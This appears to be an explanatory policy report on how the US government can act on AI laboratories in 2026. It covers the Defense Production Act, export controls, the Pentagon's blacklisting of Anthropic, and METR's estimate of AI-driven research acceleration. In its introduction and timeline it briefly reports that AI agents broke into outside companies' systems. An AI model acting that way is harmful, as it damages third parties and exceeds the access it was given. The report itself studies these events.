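# Governments and AI laboratories during rapid AI progress: the case for and against drastic state action, and what public disputes do to policy

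## What do governments and AI laboratories need from each other?

AI laboratories are companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most of the leading ones are in the United States. Private investors and technology firms have paid for nearly all of this work. Governments buy the models, worry about what criminals and rival states could do with them, and hope they will bring economic growth. The laboratories depend on governments for contracts, protection and access to chips and electricity.

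People disagree about how far a state should go in directing AI laboratories. It can buy from them and otherwise leave them alone, write rules for them, or take drastic steps such as blacklisting a laboratory, seizing it, or banning part of its work. The question became pressing in the United States in 2026, when models began to find serious flaws in widely used software, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other companies' systems, and the heads of the laboratories asked for legal limits on their own industry. Several of the resulting disputes between companies and officials took place in public, and people also disagree about whether such disputes make policy better or worse.

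### What the state wants

As a customer, a government wants good models on terms that let its agencies use them as they see fit. Laboratories restrict what customers may do with their models, and a buyer may refuse those restrictions. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in early 2026 grew out of such a disagreement.

The US government is a weak regulator of AI. The Commerce Department has a centre that tests advanced models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, the successor resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its research. Testing is voluntary. For cars, federal researchers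 run crash tests, publish the results and set national standards. For AI, the White House has not even published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge what a model had to do to pass.

The same government also promotes the industry. President Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as an engine for the stock market, according to the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. An official who slows a laboratory may therefore reduce the value of many people's pensions. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the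 White House in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

To protect national security, the government wants to keep the strongest models, and the chips that train them, away from rivals. The government's security role grew quickly after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Trump has since put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the White House, according to a Reuters story that CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some observers told the Associated Press that the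 move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected that the administration was leaving model safety to executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

The argument for state ownership starts from how much power people expect AI to confer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two if current trends hold, and thinks they would be the dominant source of any nation's military and economic strength. A government that believed this might well want to own such systems. But Amodei concludes in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that neither governments nor companies can safely hold the technology alone, and that each needs outside checks.

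### What the laboratories want

Government contracts bring a laboratory revenue and a reputation for reliability. Chips and power matter more, because laboratories cannot train models without them. Export controls require government permission before a technology goes abroad, and Amodei asks Washington to tighten its controls on advanced chips to China. Such controls slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese state. Electricity supply is also a local political issue because residents fear that data centres will raise their bills. Anthropic has pledged to cover the increases.

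Laboratories also need the government's help to prevent theft of their models. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to train it. A company can secure its own computers, but any private firm would struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Amodei's proposals would require laboratories to meet strong security standards and to work with the government against such attackers.

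Laboratories also need legal certainty from governments. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. A laboratory can plan more easily around a strict rule that it knows in advance than around an unexpected, informal request. This may be part of why OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money.

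In 2026 the laboratories also asked the state to restrain all of them at once, which companies seldom do. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The reasoning is that of the prisoner's dilemma, in which all parties would gain from restraint but each loses if it alone is restrained. A laboratory that pauses alone loses customers and staff to the others, and American officials fear that the United States would lose its lead to China if it paused alone. Only a government can restrain every domestic competitor. On 30 November Amodei proposed audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted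 in Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier in 2026 and still co-chairs the president's technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates. Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. He had made a similar charge against Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. That seems right, but a rule can drive small rivals out of business even if its backers sincerely believe in it. The better answer to Sacks is that Amodei's June proposal would apply mandatory testing only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small developers.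 But some safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter, and each reduction in the threshold would strengthen Sacks's complaint.

### Why fast progress strains the relationship

Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei notes that in about four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some American states have moved faster than Congress. California passed a transparency law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Axios counted no new federal laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September.

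Passing laws earlier would not fully solve the problem, because legislators may target the wrong danger. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma: people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic found with its own voluntary safety policy that, under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort could easily go to things that turned out to matter little. Correcting such a mistake is much harder for legislators than for a company, which can rewrite its policy in a month.

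The best evidence from inside a laboratory of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

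Anthropic gave METR about eleven weeks of access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the report's account of what METR saw: benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff. The central finding is that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index the company uses to combine many benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

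METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with wide uncertainty, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The AI mostly assisted human researchers and did not yet run the most important work alone. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them about twelve times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

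The estimate may overstate progress on messier work, because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But further automation of research could push the pace above METR's figure. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the work and said it was not confident.

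Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's report on Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify but said that full publication would show competitors how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

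The study covers one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence across the field of faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its result therefore supports the claim that progress has sped up, but provides little evidence about whether AI-assisted research is the reason.

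Even METR's low figure would matter for lawmaking. If a statute takes three years to go from first draft to enforcement, progress at 1.3 times the old pace would fit about four years' worth of change into that time, and progress at twice the old pace would fit six. Officials also learn of the change late. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR concluded that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

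The executive branch can move much faster than Congress. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. When legislation is slow, decisions tend to shift to officials who can act within days under existing powers and who do not have to explain themselves as fully as a legislature does.

### A ladder of state involvement

The measures open to a state run roughly from those that leave a laboratory the most choice to those that leave it the least:

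1. Purchase: the state buys access to a model on terms that both sides accept.
2. Voluntary testing: a laboratory lets officials examine a model before release and may decline.
3. Mandatory disclosure: a law makes laboratories publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.
4. Mandatory testing with power to block: a model must pass an outside test, and the state can stop its release.
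5. Control over access: officials decide which customers or countries may use a model.
6. Blacklisting: the state bars a laboratory's products from government systems or contract work.
7. Compelled supply: the state orders a laboratory to provide models or services on the state's terms.
8. Ownership: the state holds some or all of the company.
9. Takeover or ban: the state runs the laboratory itself, or forbids a class of AI development.

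The rungs are only loosely ordered, since a small government shareholding may trouble a laboratory less than a blacklisting does, and a state can skip rungs. During 2026 the US government bought models, tested them by agreement, controlled access to some and blacklisted a supplier, all without a federal law on disclosure or mandatory testing, two rungs that require Congress to act. Amodei favours the fourth rung, with an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, but accepts that stronger measures may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

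### When is state action drastic?

State action is drastic when it is coercive, is hard to reverse, and threatens control or survival. It is coercive if the laboratory cannot refuse without penalty. It threatens control or survival if the owners lose command of the laboratory, the company may fail, or a whole class of development stops.

The June export controls were plainly coercive. They barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched the models off for every customer. But the government withdrew the order after 18 days, and Anthropic kept control of its business and its other models. The order was reversed too soon to count as drastic, though it might well have counted if it had lasted a year. Some government involvement outlasted the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic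 had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models too, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Suppose a laboratory short of money for data centres sold the government a controlling share. Undoing the deal could take years, but the sale would not be drastic in this sense, because nobody would have forced it. It would still be a major change in who runs AI, and possibly a bad one. Blacklisting is a borderline case, because how much it threatens a laboratory's survival depends on how many of the laboratory's customers also work for the government.

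### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, its transparency law for developers of advanced models.
- October 2025: David Sacks publicly accuses Anthropic's Jack Clark of seeking regulatory capture.
- Early 2026: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
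- 7 April 2026: Anthropic discloses the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos.
- 12 to 30 June 2026: Export controls halt access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked outside companies; AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown (12th); six companies sign the White House accord (29th).
- November 2026: METR publishes its estimate (5th); Amodei and OpenAI's leaders call for new limits (30th).
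- December 2026: Democrats prepare to take control of Congress, with AI legislation among their aims.

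## Which legal powers can a government use on an AI laboratory?

No American official has general legal authority over AI laboratories. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no federal agency may restrict access to a model, or the release of its weights, without an explicit grant from Congress. Officials therefore rely on older laws about defence supply, exports, sanctions and competition. Most of these laws predate modern AI, so it is unclear how far they reach. A laboratory may have to decide whether to obey an order long before a court rules on it.

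| Power | Who holds it | Use on AI laboratories by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and excluding suppliers | Federal agencies | Used: the Pentagon excluded Anthropic |
| Priority orders and compelled contracts | The president, or agencies acting for the president | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Defence financing | The president | No known use; recent money went to energy projects |
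| Demands for information | The president | Used: a reporting duty from 2023, since withdrawn |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Used on Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers | The president, mostly through the Treasury | Discussed only |
| Antitrust and merger review | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Used to gather information |
| State lawsuits and charity oversight | State attorneys general | Used on OpenAI |
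| Seizure | The president, if a statute allows it | Discussed only |

### Buying and refusing to buy

A federal agency can choose between suppliers and write conditions into its contracts without an emergency. One such condition, the "all lawful uses" term, lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier would prefer tighter limits. Most federal contracts also let the government end them early for its own convenience. The supplier then recovers its costs but not the profit it expected.

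Exclusion goes further, because it also stops other contractors from using the product in their government work. It requires a formal finding under a statute. The Pentagon made two such findings against Anthropic; a federal court in California set one aside and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, the National Law Review reported. Exclusion can cost a laboratory a great deal of business, but it cannot force the laboratory to supply anything. The First Amendment also protects government contractors from losing work over what they say on public matters, as the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996).

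### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Its surviving parts cover orders to companies (Title I), financing (Title III), and information gathering and other matters (Title VII).

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company fill a government order before anyone else's. The president need only deem this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A priority order to a laboratory would put the government's requests first whenever computing capacity ran short. Agencies regularly use such orders, including for software. Rozenshtein (2026) treats this part of the law as settled in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

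Under Title I, the president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Officials rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but have seldom used the power since. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship. Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

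Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic on 24 February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Whether the Act would have supported him depends on what the Pentagon wanted. It may have wanted the existing Claude model without the contractual limits. The government would call that the same product on new terms, while Anthropic would call it a product it doesn't sell to anyone. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless the department directs otherwise. But the Act's allocation clause lets the president set conditions, and Rozenshtein thinks the clause's breadth arguably favours the government.

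An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to clearly authorise the government to make a company produce something it does not ordinarily make. The government could answer that the DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Courts have recently been sceptical when the government claims vast powers from vague wording, and the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. When the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused, though the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute than the DPA. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training choices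 count as editorial choices, which courts have not settled.

Hegseth never issued the Defense Production Act (DPA) order. Within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat and moved to exclude Anthropic instead, according to Lawfare. Treating Claude as a danger is hard to reconcile with the earlier position that it was indispensable to defence. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had not passed the Act so that officials could "extort American companies", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A threat can still change a company's behaviour without an order. A laboratory that defied a DPA order would risk prosecution, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order.

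Title III of the DPA lets the president fund production but not compel it. The president can make or guarantee loans, buy products, or commit to buying them later, generally after determining that national defence requires it. Congress provided $1 billion for the DPA in 2025, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has promised much of it to coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline. The president has already determined that electricity grid equipment is essential to national defence, and a president could make the same determination about power for data centres. The sums would be small for a leading laboratory. Purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act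 of 2026* (2026).

In 2023, President Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Critics objected that Congress meant the Act for present emergencies, while Biden's order dealt with future ones. Trump rescinded the order, but a later president could restore the reporting requirement without new legislation if the DPA were still in force.

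The US government may not always have the powers of the Defense Production Act (DPA), because most of the Act is temporary. Its main powers were due to end on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap budget law extended them to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). On 30 November another stopgap looked inevitable, according to CBS News (*Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*), though Congress could leave the DPA out of it. The Act lapsed for about ten months in 1990 and 1991, and again in the autumn of 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, but orders under existing ones can arguably continue, according to the law firm Haynes Boone (*Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*).

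A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and let the president use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. The new condition might restrain presidents less than it seems to, because they declare national emergencies often and on their own authority.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department sets export controls on goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Commerce usually works through published rules, but it can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for particular exports.

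In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the department's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

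It is also unclear whether access to a model is an export. Sending a copy of the weights abroad transfers the technology itself, so Commerce can probably control it. The Biden administration wrote a rule for weights in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped it that May, but the statute behind the rule remains. But a customer who types a prompt receives an answer, not the weights. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling such access a release of technology is "a considerable stretch".

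Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. The same essay argues that this possibility should not make access to a model a controlled release, because the rules on deemed exports treat ordinary software differently. They leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

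Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt. An Anthropic customer sued over the letter on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later.

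Commerce's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. Outsiders can do little to test that statement because the letters are confidential and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. A company can still argue that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

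Export controls can stop a laboratory from sending technology to foreigners, but they cannot make it deliver anything to the American government, and no court ruling would change that.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies when a president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a president might try to use IEEPA to stop a laboratory from serving certain countries.

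The Berman Amendment bars the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to restrict the exchange of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. IEEPA is even less useful for taking control of an American laboratory, because it lets the president confiscate property only from foreigners who took part in hostilities or attacks against the United States.

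### Antitrust, mergers and the states

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that illegally maintains a monopoly, and they can challenge mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must report large deals in advance and wait, usually for 30 days, while officials review them. But the agencies must persuade a judge before they can block a merger or break up a firm. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020, and the trial court did not decide on remedies until 2025. The department asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including a stake in Anthropic, but later dropped the request. The FTC can also demand information from companies. In 2024 it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors to hand over details of their partnerships.

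If laboratories privately agreed to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as illegal collusion under antitrust law. The DPA offers a possible way round this, because companies that join a voluntary agreement under government supervision gain a defence against antitrust suits. Trump invoked this part of the Act for munitions makers, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Most of the DPA has an expiry date, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section on voluntary agreements as permanent. It also lists the section on foreign investment as permanent, which lets the president block or undo a foreign takeover that threatens national security.

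State attorneys general can sue companies for deceiving or endangering the public, and a judge can fine the companies or order them to change their practices. California's attorney general can also enforce SB 53, the state's transparency law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, have additional power over it. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, they won commitments on safety and nonprofit control before agreeing not to object. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. More suits may follow, since Democrats won attorney-general offices from Republicans in five states that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Congress could pass a law overriding state AI laws, but a president cannot override them by executive order alone.

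### Constitutional limits

The main precedent on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a planned steelworkers' strike that he thought might cause ammunition shortages. Truman relied on the president's general executive power and role as commander in chief. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three.

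The Court left open the possibility that the government could lawfully seize a company. Officials had seized property more than fifty times during the Second World War under statutes passed by Congress, according to EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court*. Truman had no such statute. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. The DPA did contain a procedure for taking property, but the government told the Court it was too cumbersome for the crisis.

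Courts still use the three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion:

1. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, because the president then acts with the powers of both branches.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on abstract legal theory.
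3. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. It survives only if the Constitution gives the matter to the president alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Recent government stakes in private firms avoid this problem because the companies consented, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains.

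The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, even if the seizure is lawful. Courts normally set this at market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so secret model weights would probably qualify. Anthropic's reported valuation exceeds $900 billion, about 60% of the record $1.5 trillion defence budget that the administration is seeking, and only Congress could provide such a sum. Regulation is much cheaper for the state because a rule that merely lowers a company's value, such as one that delays a release, seldom counts as a taking.

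The First Amendment also limits pressure that officials apply through other companies. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers followed up with visits, and a distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban books.

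In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator, of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court held unanimously that her conduct, if it happened as alleged, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but they may not threaten those others with legal penalties to suppress the group's speech. An appeals court later found Vullo immune from damages, so a valid First Amendment claim does not guarantee a remedy.

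The same rule would stop an official from threatening to investigate a cloud company unless it dropped a laboratory that had criticised the president. The laboratory would have to show that its speech prompted the threat. Anthropic failed on a similar point in its appeal, because the judges found that a contract dispute had led to its exclusion.

### A worked example: handing over the weights

Suppose a president wants a laboratory to hand over the weights of its best model and to keep serving the government, and the laboratory refuses both.

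Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is the closest fit. If the laboratory already sells the government access to the model, a priority order could probably require it to continue, and the laboratory would have few grounds to object if the order kept its usual terms. If the president also wanted the usage restrictions removed, the case would depend on whether a model without them counts as a new product, which is unsettled.

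A laboratory that sells only access to its models does not supply weights to anyone, so Commerce's regulations would let it refuse an order for them by default. The government could argue that the allocation power in Title I of the DPA covers weights, because the Act's definition of "materials" includes technical information that goes with a product. A court would probably reject this, because Congress put the power to requisition property in a separate part of the Act, Title II, in 1950 and let that part expire in 1953. If the president simply ordered officials to take the weights, the laboratory could use the same history to argue that the order falls in Jackson's third category.

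Government lawyers might also use the Selective Service Act of 1948. It still lets a president order supplies for the armed forces, if Congress has authorised their purchase, and take over the plant of a company that refuses. But Congress wrote the Act for factories and mines, and the government would have to persuade a court that a model's weights, which are a file of numbers, are the kind of article or material Congress meant.

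The other powers would help mainly as bargaining tools. The Commerce Department could restrict the laboratory's foreign sales, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for the model weights. Excluding the laboratory from government work would hurt it, but the government would also lose the service it wanted to keep.

The president would need Congress to pass a new requisition power that clearly covered model weights, and to fund compensation, to take the weights on firm legal ground without the laboratory's consent. The government would then own a copy of one model, which newer models might soon surpass. It would also need the laboratory's researchers to keep improving the model, and they could resign.

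## What happened when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic?

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, after the two failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. The two courts that reviewed the matter disagreed about why. A trial judge in California found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, while an appeals court in Washington viewed the blacklisting as a lawful response to a contract dispute. The courts applied different statutes and reviewed different government actions, but they interpreted some of the same events in opposite ways.

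### The contract and the two refusals

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

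Military users had a version of Claude called Claude Gov, with looser usage restrictions than ordinary customers had. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the contract barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

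In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to include such a term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The Pentagon could in principle have answered that objection with tests. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also thought existing law had not been written for what AI makes possible. The objection about the law is harder for a government to accept from a supplier, because the company would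 be withholding something the law allows.

From December to March, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Meanwhile both sides argued in public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for limits on AI surveillance and AI weapons in democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and unnamed insiders described the talks to reporters.

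When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

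### The announcements of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out, and Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a boycott, but Hegseth did not withdraw the order.

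Within hours of the Pentagon's announcement, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which the news site The Information later published. He called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater", and wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. The memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because Amodei was writing about a rival's contract on the day Anthropic lost its own. But the deal does support Hegseth's claim that the Pentagon had other suppliers.

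The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury and State Department soon cut ties too. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they all stood, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The Pentagon wrote its justification after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael's four-page memo is dated 2 March, the next working day. In it, he argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that the risk had grown during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

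Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

### One dispute, two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Both let officials exclude a supplier that poses such a risk, but they define it differently.

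| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law of 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Where it applies | The Pentagon's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
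| Which court reviewed it | The federal trial court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

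The outcome depended largely on the last verb in each definition, which was "subvert" in one and "manipulate" in the other. Subverting a system means working against its owner, but a person can manipulate something innocently, as a pilot does with an aircraft's controls. Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is neither a saboteur nor an adversary.

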